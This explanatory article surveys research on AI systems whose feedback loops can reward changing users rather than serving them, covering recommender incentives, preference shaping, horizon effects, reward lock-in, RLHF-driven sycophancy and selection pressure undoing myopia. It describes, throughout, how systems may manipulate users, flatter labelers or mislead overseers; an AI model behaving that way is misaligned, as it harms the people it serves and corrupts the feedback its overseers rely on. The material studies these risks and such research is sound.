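# Which deployment architectures give an AI model a closed optimization loop over its users

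## What is a closed optimization loop over users?

A closed optimization loop over users is a repeating process in which an AI system senses a person's state, acts on that person, scores the result, and changes its behavior based on the score. "User state" means what someone currently wants, believes and feels, so far as it affects how that person responds to the system. Recommendation feeds, chat assistants and software agents all contain parts of such a loop. Which parts they contain matters because a complete loop can raise a system's score either by serving people better or by changing them so that they are easier to serve.

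In March 2018 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google and the main developer of the deep-learning library Keras, argued against one such loop in a widely shared Twitter thread. Facebook had just admitted that the data firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly acquired information on 50 million of its users. Chollet was less worried about the loss of privacy than about Facebook's use of what people read as "a psychological control vector", a phrase that appears in Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018). His core argument, as VentureBeat reported it, was that algorithms would come to see everything people do and believe and to control all the information they consume. He added that the threat did not depend on superintelligent AI.

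Learning about people and choosing what they see are both familiar powers on their own. A census office collects a great deal of information about people without showing them anything, and a newspaper chooses what people read but learns little about how each reader responds. An operator with both powers can find out which content has the effect it wants.

*What Worries Me About AI* followed on 28 March 2018. On his own site, Chollet summarizes the essay as advice to developers not to use AI to manipulate users, but to give it to them as a tool for greater agency. Mind Matters' *AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You* quotes the essay's description of the mechanism. An algorithm may detect that certain content shifted the views of people with a psychological profile close to yours, then show you whatever it predicts will work best on you. The essay also forecast that, in the long run,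 the algorithm might write the content itself. Chat assistants now write every answer for the person who asked.

The journalist Glenn Greenwald replied to the thread that Google also exploits AI with little transparency. Chollet rejected the comparison, partly because of Facebook's leadership and record. Fil Menczer, a professor of informatics at Indiana University, told Nautilus that both search engines and social media try to predict what will engage someone. Menczer's point is the better guide, because the mechanism depends on what a system can sense, show and learn, regardless of the company's character. Mind Matters objected that people can limit their contact with social media just as they can limit their trips to a supermarket, where every shelf is also a sales device. That is true of people who do limit it, but a supermarket has the same layout for every customer and does not change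 it between visits according to what worked on each of them.

In Chollet's example, the operator wants to spread a particular view, but the mechanism doesn't require such an intention. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) focuses on systems that might come to manipulate people without any designer intending it, because manipulation happened to earn a better score.

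### The four links

In control engineering, a system is closed loop when its parts connect in a cycle and open loop when something interrupts that cycle, according to the feedback textbook on Caltech's site. A system that learns from people needs four links in its cycle: sensing the user's state (observation), influencing that state (action), scoring the result (measurement), and changing later behaviour because of the score (update).

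The thermostat is a stock example of automatic control, and appears in a control textbook from Pearson. An ordinary thermostat reads the temperature, switches the furnace on, reads again and switches it off. This is a closed loop, but the thermostat's rule never changes. Suppose a more advanced thermostat has to bring the bedroom to 20 degrees by seven in the morning. It reads the temperature overnight (observation), starts the furnace at some hour (action), records how far from 20 degrees the room was at seven (measurement), and starts earlier or later on the next cold night (update). After a few weeks it heats this house well, even though nobody programmed in the thickness of the walls.

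A closed loop over a user can be mundane. *Promptile* (2026) describes a tool that suggests fragments of a user's earlier prompts while the user writes a new one for a language model. The tool matches the current situation to earlier ones (observation) and offers a fragment (action). It records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises the fragment (measurement), then raises or lowers that fragment's priority in comparable situations (update). Few people would object to this tool, but the same four steps in a newsfeed alarmed Chollet, so their presence alone does not determine whether a loop is harmful.

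Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, trace a similar cycle through feeds and chat assistants. A feed observes clicks, follows, dwell time and reactions. An assistant receives requests, corrections, disclosures and return visits, and it can ask questions to draw out more. A feed influences users mostly by selecting and ordering what others wrote, while an assistant can write an explanation that meets an objection the user has just raised. Their cycle includes a step for inference, which the four-link scheme counts as observation, but no separate step for scoring. Scoring is the step to look for in chat assistants, because an assistant can soften its tone in response to a complaint without scoring anything, much as the plain thermostat reacts to a cold room.

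Where a score does exist, it can come from what people say or what they do. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) distinguishes explicit signals, such as ratings and configuration choices, from implicit ones, such as the topics a person pursues or avoids, the phrasings that make them ask again, and when they leave. Users often see the effects of explicit signals, but they may not notice adaptation to implicit ones, which builds up over repeated interactions.

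A system needs all four links to get better at influencing a particular person. Peet's *Lecture 1* defines an open-loop controller as one with actuation but no measurement. Examples are a furnace on a timer and a pamphlet sent to every household with no follow-up. A polling model that only forecasts opinions takes no action, so its forecasts may become more accurate without changing those opinions. A program without an update can log every reaction and still treat the next user exactly as it treated the first. Losing observation does the least damage. A system that cannot tell its users apart can still try two messages, count the responses and choose the one that works better on average, but it cannot fit the message to one person's mood or doubts.

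Sometimes people outside the software supply the missing link. If engineers read that program's logs and release whichever version scored best, they perform the update themselves, and the loop closes through the company. Users can also supply or withhold a link. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation (2026)* models a personal AI whose owner decides which data sources it may read and can revoke access after a bad experience. The owner can therefore cut off observation, but a system whose actions please its owner may also gain access to more data.

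### Policies, rewards and weights

A policy is the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. A reward is the number that scores a result. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the standard goal as the policy π that maximizes

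E_π [ Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the action, R is the reward, and E_π is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. H is the optimization horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count. For settings in which people change, the same paper adds a variable θ for a person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what happens. The next situation and the next cognitive state then follow a joint probability:

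T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

The person's next state θ_{t+1} depends partly on the system's action a_t. In this model, the person is part of the environment that the policy acts on.

A bandit is a simpler learner that scores each choice separately. It is named after the slot machine because it works like a gambler who pulls one of several levers, notes the payout, and gradually favours the levers that pay. It does not account for how a choice might affect later payouts, so its horizon is a single step.

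Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. However many people use a model with fixed weights, only its input changes from one conversation to the next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and developers fit a reward function to those judgements and then train the model to score highly on it. When the judges are hired labelers rather than the model's eventual users, the training loop runs over the labelers.

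### How real loops differ

Systems that have all four links can still be very different. One difference is whether the system adapts to a user based on that user's own reactions or on other people's. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents (2026)*, a reward model scores each answer based on the user's follow-up message. The score adjusts two lists of numbers that represent that user, one that resets when the session ends and one that persists. These lists help decide which stored notes about the user's preferences go into the next prompt. The algorithm in Chollet's essay learns from people who resemble you and applies the result to you. A population-wide loop like this can be powerful even if each person supplies very little data, because a million users together provide more trials than any individual would sit through.

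Loops also differ in how long one cycle takes. *Dynamic Personalization Through Continuous Feedback Loops in Interactive AI Systems (2026)* distinguishes between static profiles that operators refresh infrequently in batches, learning systems that typically update daily or weekly, and systems that update continuously. The agent with two lists of numbers completes a cycle at every message. Shorter cycles allow more trials and give the person less time to change for unrelated reasons, which would make the score harder to interpret.

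The horizon is separate from speed, since a system may update every second and still optimize only for the next click. Carroll and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that a recommender cannot lead anyone into addiction in a single step, but a capable one that optimizes over many steps could try to shift a user gradually.

Finally, loops differ in what they update. Li and colleagues distinguish adaptation within the current conversation, retrieval of stored information, and changes to the model's parameters, and they do not assume that assistants learn new weights from each conversation. A system with fixed weights can still be updated, because a score can change the stored information, as it does in the agent above. The score can also decide which version of a model is kept. An A/B test gives two versions to different groups of users and keeps the more successful one, which forms an outer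 loop around any learning within each version.

### Adapting to people and changing them

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues has an example that helps distinguish several things people often confuse. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

Suppose the assistant learns that Alice prefers lentils to salad, and suggests lentils. This is adaptation, in which the system changes to fit her tastes without changing them. Now suppose she grows fond of lentils because they keep appearing at the top of the list, but the assistant's score would have been the same if she hadn't. Her preferences have changed as a side effect. An assistant that talks to someone every day will cause some changes like this whatever its developers do. *Constructive Alignment*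 (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak, and judge a medical treatment differently when they hear its survival rate instead of the equivalent mortality rate. Even asking people what they want can change their answer.

Preference shaping is a change in what users want that the system causes and that raises the system's score. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, developers trained an assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and during training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than nagging her about vegetables. So the assistant soothes her, and Alice eats badly without guilt and really is satisfied. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences (2026)* calls one commercial or political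 form of this "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of what the user wants. A formal test for a control incentive distinguishes shaping from a side effect by whether influencing the user is a means to a higher score. A change may well begin as an accident, but once it has raised the score, the update makes the behaviour that caused it more likely.

Whether any of this amounts to manipulation is a further question, and researchers have no agreed definition. Carroll and colleagues identify four axes along which definitions vary:

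- Incentives: whether influence on a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: whether the system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how the influence serves its objective. They use the word without any claim about the system's moral status.
- Covertness: how far the person is unaware of what the system is trying to change. In their account, someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it is undergoing persuasion, and someone who knows and does not assent is undergoing coercion.
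- Harm: whether the influence leaves the person worse off, which requires some view of how the person would have fared otherwise.

In practice, influence can be high on one axis and low on another. Software that orders maths exercises to improve learning has an incentive to change what students believe, and it needs that incentive to be useful. A language model may produce manipulative text because its training data contained a lot of it, even though the model was never rewarded for the effect on the reader. Switching the default on organ donor forms from opt-in to opt-out works largely through inertia, yet many people think the result is good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* reports a common expert usage that combines a goal with covertness but does not mention harm, in which manipulation means influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or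 understanding.

Alice's assistant clearly had an incentive. Whether its influence was covert depends on what she understood about its training. Harm is the hardest to judge, because the outcome would have horrified Alice at the start, yet she has no complaint at the end. One possible baseline is natural preference evolution, the course her preferences would have taken had the system not acted, but Carroll and colleagues warn that choosing a baseline involves value judgements. It is also unclear whether the absence of a recommender means a random feed, a competitor's product, or no platform at all.

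### Four architectures

Four common ways of deploying an AI system combine these parts differently.

A chat assistant answers messages with a language model whose weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use it. Within a conversation, the model's input includes what the user has written so far.

An agent with memory keeps information about the user between sessions and may also use other software to carry out tasks. When a new session begins, the system retrieves some of that information and gives it to the model.

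A recommender that learns online selects posts, videos or products for each user and records clicks, viewing time or other reactions. It uses those reactions to adjust its later selections while it continues to serve people.

To train a model on live user feedback, a developer deploys a language model and collects users' ratings, reactions, accepted edits or signs of continued use. The developer then uses these signals to update the model's weights and deploys the updated model to users.

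## When does a loop reward changing users instead of serving them?

A recommender can get more clicks by finding posts that a person already likes, or by turning the person into someone who clicks more. A causal influence diagram shows whether changing the user could increase clicks. A numerical model of changing preferences shows when changing the user would increase clicks more than serving them as they are.

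### The path test

A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. It has a decision node for the system's choice, one or more utility nodes for the score, and ordinary nodes for everything else that matters. Arrows into the decision node show what information the system has when it chooses. The arrows never form a circle, so a diagram of a single choice shows one pass around a loop.

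Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, illustrate control incentives with a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer can use attendance to improve results and has a control incentive over it. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no control incentive over illness because the decision doesn't affect who falls ill.

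To define this exactly, let D be the decision, X some other variable and U the total score. X_d is the value that X would take if the decision were d. U_{X_d} is the score when X takes that value but everything else follows from the actual decision. A control incentive over X exists if, under every optimal policy, there is a situation and an alternative decision d for which

E[ U_{X_d} | what the system observes ] ≠ E[ U | what the system observes ].

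In the lecturer's case, this means imagining that the lecture stays offline but attendance is what it would have been if the lecture were online. If this changes the expected test results, the decision affects them at least partly through attendance.

The graphical test follows from this definition. A diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive over X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision D through X to the score U. The path is necessary because the decision must be able to affect X, and X must be able to affect the score. To prove the converse, Carey and colleagues build a case in which every variable on the path copies the one before it and all other variables are zero, so the score depends entirely on what the decision does to X. This proves that some system with that diagram has the incentive, but a particular system with the same diagram may not.

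In the recommender version of the problem, the decision is which posts to show and the score is the number of clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because some suit the user better than others, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The indirect path meets the condition, so a control incentive over opinions is possible. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) suggests that if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict, posts that provoke strong emotions could raise the click rate. The opinions the user held beforehand also affect clicks, but no arrow runs to them from the posts, so there is no control incentive over them.

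The single decision can also be the choice of a whole policy, so the test extends to a recommender that acts thousands of times. The path exists even when the interaction lasts one step. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that people typically read a post before deciding whether to like it, so the post can change their mood first. Likewise, a language model's summary can influence a labeler before they rate it, leading them to reward it for sounding credible even though it misses key points.

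This makes the test easy to pass. Almost any system whose score comes from people's reactions to its output has a path through their state. The path uses only two of the four links, action and measurement. The diagram also doesn't show how large any gain is, so a system could pass even if changing its users earned it far less than serving them.

### A model in which the user's judgement changes

Carroll and colleagues provide the numbers in their 2024 paper. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov decision process, a model in which the next situation depends only on the current situation and the action. Its reward function stays fixed. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has a different reward function for each user state:

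M = ⟨ S, Θ, A, T, R_θ ⟩

- S is the set of situations outside the user's mind.
- Θ is the set of possible user states.
- A is the set of actions available to the system.
- T is the joint probability of the next situation and user state.
- R_θ is the reward function of a user in state θ.

The same step can therefore have several scores, one from the user's current state and others from earlier or possible later states. If no policy is optimal according to every reachable user state, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. Someone then has to decide whose judgement counts, because the model doesn't specify this.

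In their main example, a system can either expose a user named Bob to conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. In his natural state, Bob scores exposure at −100 and inaction at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores exposure at +100 and inaction at −100.

Suppose each step's score comes from Bob as he is when the system acts. Exposing him at all H steps earns −100 the first time and +100 each time after, for a total of 100H − 200, while doing nothing earns 10H.

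| Horizon (steps) | Always expose Bob | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

At any horizon above two steps, exposing Bob yields a higher score. No policy that mixes the two actions scores higher than the better of the two columns. Converting Bob is a means to the score, so this is preference shaping.

One could object that the numbers are wrong because, if Bob really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should object more strongly the longer he would remain one. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to protect the outcome he prefers, and the two Bobs would keep adjusting their scores to outweigh each other.

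Adding up the scores also assumes that a point means the same to Bob before and after his conversion. In another of the paper's examples, the user prefers inaction to influence in both states, scoring them 5 and 0 before being influenced and 25 and 20 afterwards. Over two steps, doing nothing twice earns 10, while influencing the user and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25. The total favours influence, which the user rejects both before and after, because the influenced user scores everything higher. A satisfaction score could have the same flaw if an assistant found a way to make people rate it more generously without becoming more useful to them.

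The same mathematics can describe welcome help. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. Once a nudge gets her exercising, she wants more nudges in the future, even when she is tired. Her four scores are identical to Bob's. So the model can show that a score rewards changing someone, but judging whether the change is harmful or good requires more information about the case.

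### How the horizon changes the incentive

The system incurs Bob's initial objection only once. If he scored that first exposure at −1,000 instead of −100, exposure would still overtake inaction, at 13 steps instead of three. Carroll and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for finite problems with two user states, θ_0 before the influence and θ_1 after it. They assume that each action has a certain outcome, that the system can reach a situation where the influence is possible, and that the user can never change back. They define the long-run average reward of a policy π as

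r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) × (total reward over the first h steps, starting from s and θ),

where each step's reward comes from the user's state at that step. Let s_0 be the starting situation, s′ the situation just after the influence, and Π_0 the set of policies that never influence the user. If some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_1) − max_{π_0 ∈ Π_0} r̄(π_0, s_0, θ_0) > ε

for some positive ε, then at a sufficiently long horizon every optimal policy influences the user.

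If an influenced user yields a higher long-run average reward than the best the system could achieve without influence, then influence is optimal over a long enough horizon. The proof works because influencing the user takes a fixed number of steps. Any reward lost during those steps, averaged over the whole horizon, shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, while the difference in long-run averages remains. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he reverts when the system does nothing, but the same reasoning applies to his case. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the horizon must be, and it could be longer than any that developers use.

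Shorter horizons can be less safe, as the paper's clickbait example shows. A recommender can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait brings more immediate reward but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A myopic recommender ignores that later loss and shows clickbait to any user who is not yet disillusioned. A recommender that looks at least two steps ahead each time it chooses will show news. If it instead plans for a session with a fixed end, clickbait is still optimal at the last step, because there is no later reward to lose. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

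A longer horizon may remove clickbait but make slower strategies possible, such as encouraging addiction. Influencing users can also become optimal and then stop being optimal as the horizon grows. In one constructed case, influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points at the third and one point less at each step after that, while inaction earns 1 point at every step. Influence is optimal only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps.

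These examples show why earlier researchers who disagreed about whether to shorten or lengthen horizons could each find supporting cases. The horizon affects which influences a system can carry out, whether the gains arrive in time to offset the losses, and whether the score includes the eventual harm. A designer would need to know the timing of each possible influence to choose a safe horizon, and training may still respond to later effects even when the horizon is nominally short.

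### Whose judgement does training maximize?

In Bob's case, each score reflected his judgement at that moment. Other training methods use judgements from a different time, often without anyone deciding this. Carroll and colleagues match common methods to the objectives they most resemble.

| Objective | Quantity to maximize | Similar training method | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | Reinforcement-learning recommenders | Expose him if the horizon exceeds two steps |
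| Final reward | Σ R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | RLHF, if each token is a step | Expose him at any horizon |
| Initial reward | Σ R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | A reward model learned once and then optimized over long interactions | Expose him only if he starts as a conspiracy theorist |
| Myopic reward | R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), one step at a time | Myopic recommenders; RLHF, if each answer is a step | Expose him only if he is currently a conspiracy theorist |

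A recommender that learns from clicks over a long horizon maximizes real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Earlier recommendations may have helped shape those preferences.

Final reward scores every step by the user's preferences at the end. A single exposure earns +100 from the converted Bob, while inaction earns +10 from the natural Bob, so exposure scores higher even at a horizon of one step. The score ignores his original objection. RLHF resembles this objective if each token, a small piece of generated text, counts as a step. Labelers compare answers after reading them, so the answers may already have influenced their judgement. Carroll and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, in which a model flatters people or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy, and to answers that win approval by sounding authoritative or hiding information.

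If each whole answer counts as one step, the same RLHF training is myopic, because the developer scores each answer without counting its effect on the rest of the conversation. Either way, flattery that works on the labelers will probably also work on many users, but training does not measure whether it does.

When feedback comes from users, the timing of their ratings matters. If a developer optimized a model over whole conversations and users rated each answer as it arrived, the objective would resemble real-time reward. A single rating at the end would make it resemble final reward, and the model could gain by talking users out of their earlier complaints.

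These matches are approximate. One assumption behind them is that the system's information reveals which state a person is in. In practice, a learned reward model may blend the judgements of many people in many states. Carroll and colleagues expect that such a blend would usually still create incentives for influence, but that those incentives would be harder to analyse.

### Lock-in

Initial reward scores a system only by what the user wanted at the start, so a later change of mind can neither raise nor lower the score. This is a problem when what the user first wanted was unhealthy. In one example, a developer learns a reward model from the current preferences of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, and then optimizes the chatbot over long simulated conversations. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developer learns the model, the chatbot may keep encouraging them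 even after he would have come to question them.

A system optimized for a user's initial preferences can keep acting on them after the user changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when a developer learns his preferences, the best policy under that initial reward is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he then happens to return to his natural state and wants the content to stop, the policy still shows it, because his new objection does not count toward the reward. Relearning his preferences at regular intervals may not help, since after constant exposure Bob will probably ask for more.

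Maximizing initial reward can also lead people to abandon the preferences it is based on. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that maximizes his initial reward encourages him to take up poetry and keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate it. Derek then scores each step of his life at −10, but the assistant's score is still based on his old ambition.

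The assistant is not rewarded for Derek's change of heart itself, so under the path test the change is a side effect of getting him to write poetry. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition that includes such cases, on the grounds that accidental influence can also do harm.

### Influence compared with what?

Under the broader definition, a policy π influences the user if the user's state follows a different course than it would have under a policy of inaction, π_noop:

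P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

Natural preference evolution is how users' preferences would change if the system took no action. An objective counts as creating an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes preferences evolve differently from that. Even a score that rewards only the randomness of a system's actions could create such an incentive, if random behaviour changed users' preferences.

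Every judgement about influence then depends on what inaction means. Social media researchers have perhaps most often used a reverse chronological feed as the baseline, but they still debate which baseline is right. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues counted showing news as inaction because a recommender based on upvotes would probably show it by default. They acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If they had taken clickbait as the default, showing news would have counted as influence. The baseline is no clearer for a chat assistant. Someone without one might use a search engine, ask a friend or drop the question, and each could lead to a different opinion.

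A baseline of no change would not work, because people's preferences change anyway. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that hunger, arousal and scarcity alter what people choose, and that priorities shift over a lifetime. Reward-learning methods pick up such temporary states along with lasting preferences. Someone who has just eaten breakfast does not want another, so a model that treats every such shift as a new reward function could count serving breakfast as influence. Carroll and colleagues doubt that fullness should count as a preference change, but they also think it is very hard to separate preferences from everything else that affects a person's ratings.

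The path test checks only whether the system can raise its score through the user, so it requires a correct causal diagram but no policy of inaction. Everitt and colleagues note that many of the causal links follow from how developers design a system and its objective. But developers don't design the links inside the user, such as those between mood, opinion and clicking, so they have to learn about them from evidence.

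### From an incentive to behaviour

Both methods describe what an optimal policy would do, and a real system may fall well short of that. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly, and only if a system is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes a control incentive, which concerns what optimal policies would gain or lose by controlling a variable, from an intention, which concerns why a system chose its policy. A recommender may have an incentive to change users' opinions without having learned that the posts it shows can do so.

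Bob's case shows how a learner might miss the incentive. If it tries exposure once and then goes back to doing nothing, it receives −100 from the natural Bob and another −100 from the converted Bob, who wanted more. Both results count against exposure. The learner benefits only if it tries exposure again while Bob is converted, and it must then connect that benefit with the earlier step that converted him. Training on many users makes this sequence more likely to occur by chance, but it also adds variation that can hide the pattern.

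Ward and colleagues consider it unclear whether current systems manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues also leave open whether deployed reinforcement-learning recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies. Their examples prove that certain objectives can reward changing users, but not how often systems learn to do this in real training.

A system may change people's preferences even if it has no control incentive over them. Carey and colleagues warn that one variable can act as a proxy for another. Suppose a recommender's score depends on a user's mood but not on their political opinions. If the posts that best improve the score through mood also make people's opinions more extreme, the recommender may learn to show those posts. A developer who checked only for a path through political opinions would find no incentive, even as those opinions changed.

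## Can a short-sighted learner still end up optimizing its users?

A myopic learner scores each action only by its immediate result, so it has no incentive to influence a user slowly by accepting a worse result now to make the user easier to please later. *MONA* (2025) uses myopic optimization to remove an agent's incentive to prepare for later reward hacking (raising the score by a route the designers did not intend), but the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves its actions. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran small simulations in which a slower process selected among myopic learners, and found that myopia often did not persist.

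### Hidden incentives

Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it receives. Snow changes the data for a crash-prediction model trained in summer, but the model did not cause that shift. A collision alarm causes a desirable shift when it prevents crashes. A recommender can change who uses a service, for example by driving moderate readers away with inflammatory articles, or it can change what the same readers want. Only the second kind of change can be preference shaping, but both can make clicks easier to predict.

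Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would raise the score. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. The path test in a causal influence diagram shows only whether an incentive can be present. Whether the incentive is revealed also depends on the learning algorithm, and a myopic algorithm may hide an incentive without removing it. A later change to the training process could reveal it, even if the score stays the same.

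### Two small tests

The researchers built two "unit tests" to find out which algorithms reveal such incentives. The tasks are simple enough that a learner would almost certainly act on any incentive it could detect.

In the prediction task, the learner guesses two numbers at every step. Both come from bell curves centred on zero and the penalty is the squared error, so the best guess for each is zero. If the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 raises the current step's expected penalty by about 0.25 and lowers the next step's by the first number's usual variance. If that variance is larger than 0.25, the guess reduces the total expected penalty over the two steps.

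The other task is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers gave future rewards no weight, so a myopic learner should defect. A learner failed the test if it cooperated more often than it defected, because cooperating means giving up reward now to reach a more rewarding state. A recommender would be doing the same if it gave up clicks today to make its users click more tomorrow.

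Learners trained by ordinary methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel. At a set interval of training steps, PBT scores all the learners, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's own objective stayed short-sighted, but large populations often failed. They failed more often than small ones because an unusual learner that does well by cooperating is more likely to appear in them and spread. Failures were also more common with short intervals, which allow more rounds of selection.

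### Why selection undoes myopia

PBT can favour cooperation because it works on a longer time scale than the learners do. If selection happens every ten steps, a learner's score on the tenth step depends partly on what it did on the ninth. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced PBT with an outer loop that adjusted the learners to maximize their total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

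PBT, however, produced cooperation even when it selected after every step. The researchers attribute this to a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state its past actions created. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier, so it is collecting the reward for that choice. In their example, no learner plans ahead and each score covers only one step. Five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, so PBT copies it over another learner, which also earns 1/2 the first time it defects. After that, each defector is in the state its own earlier defection created and earns −1/2, less than the remaining cooperators earn.

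Krueger and colleagues found the same correlation in Q-learning without PBT. Their Q-learner averaged the rewards that followed each action and usually chose the action with the higher average. Although it gave future rewards no weight, it still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. If each action had followed cooperation and defection equally often, defection would have averaged 0 and cooperation −1/2. In practice, cooperation usually followed cooperation and earned 0. An occasional defection earned 1/2 and made defecting look attractive, but a few more in a row earned −1/2 each and brought defection's average back down.

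This result is fragile. All 30 runs, including the original five, started from a special set-up with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, and ten of them ended in mostly cooperative behaviour. Without that set-up, Q-learning always learned to defect. The case for selection as a cause is stronger, since PBT did not require the set-up.

### A simulated news service

The researchers also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article the reader will click and puts that article at the top. The reader's interest in that type of article then rises. Readers of the same type also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the top article.

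The experiment had 20 trials of 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training (PBT), which selected for accuracy every ten steps. Selection raised accuracy faster. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

More accurate recommenders might change readers more even without selection, so the researchers also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. PBT caused more shift than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and caused less below that level. The researchers infer that only relatively strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. If this holds for real systems, a safety test on a weak prototype could miss the problem.

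The simulation's rules guarantee that recommenders change people, so it can't show that they do. It shows that selection can increase the change, but only with a fairly even mix of readers at the start and an audience that changed faster than its interests. Krueger and colleagues call the environment an extremely crude representation of reality.

### Context swapping

Context swapping, a proposed remedy, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. With N learners and N copies, learner i works in copy (i + t) mod N at step t. If N is larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round. A learner that cooperates therefore benefits the next learner in that copy, and its own score falls behind.

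In the unit tests, rotation reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without population-based training (PBT). In every run, it also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation. However, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time when there were only ten learners and selection happened after every step.

In the news simulation, rotation made no significant difference to how fast or how far readers changed under PBT, and it impaired learning without PBT. All the copies started with the same readers but diverged, so the best recommendations in one copy could be wrong in another. Krueger and colleagues concluded that rotation doesn't suit such an environment. A company that rotated its users among different models would probably have the same difficulty, because real users differ from the start.

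### A/B tests as an outer loop

An A/B test selects among versions much as population-based training (PBT) selects among learners. Each group of users stays with one version throughout a week-long test, so by the last day that version is serving people it has already influenced. A score for the whole week includes delayed effects of the first day's posts or answers. A score for the last day alone would include them too, because the users' state by then depends partly on which version they had. A retention target includes delayed effects explicitly, since it measures who comes back.

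A company that repeatedly updates its model could end up favouring versions that change users in profitable ways, even if each version is short-sighted or has frozen weights. This is an inference from toy experiments in which population-based training chose among as many as 1,000 learners, sometimes after every step. A typical A/B test compares far fewer versions over several days, so each test selects more weakly.

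Carroll and colleagues argue mathematically that a recommender can optimize a long-term metric while choosing one item at a time, if it chooses each item by its predicted long-term result. They cite YouTube's 2016 recommender, which used watch time over a whole session. Let Q̂(s, a) be the predicted result of showing item a in situation s. The recommender shows the item with the highest Q̂, records what happens, refits Q̂ to the new data and repeats. This alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it, a standard method of reinforcement learning. With accurate enough estimates, it converges on the best policy for the long-term metric. The effective horizon is then the longest one in the metrics, even though each choice looks myopic. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a bandit recommender aimed at what users do over 60 days. Carroll and colleagues caution that accurate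 estimates are hard to obtain, that conditions change, and that real recommenders also filter and reorder their results.

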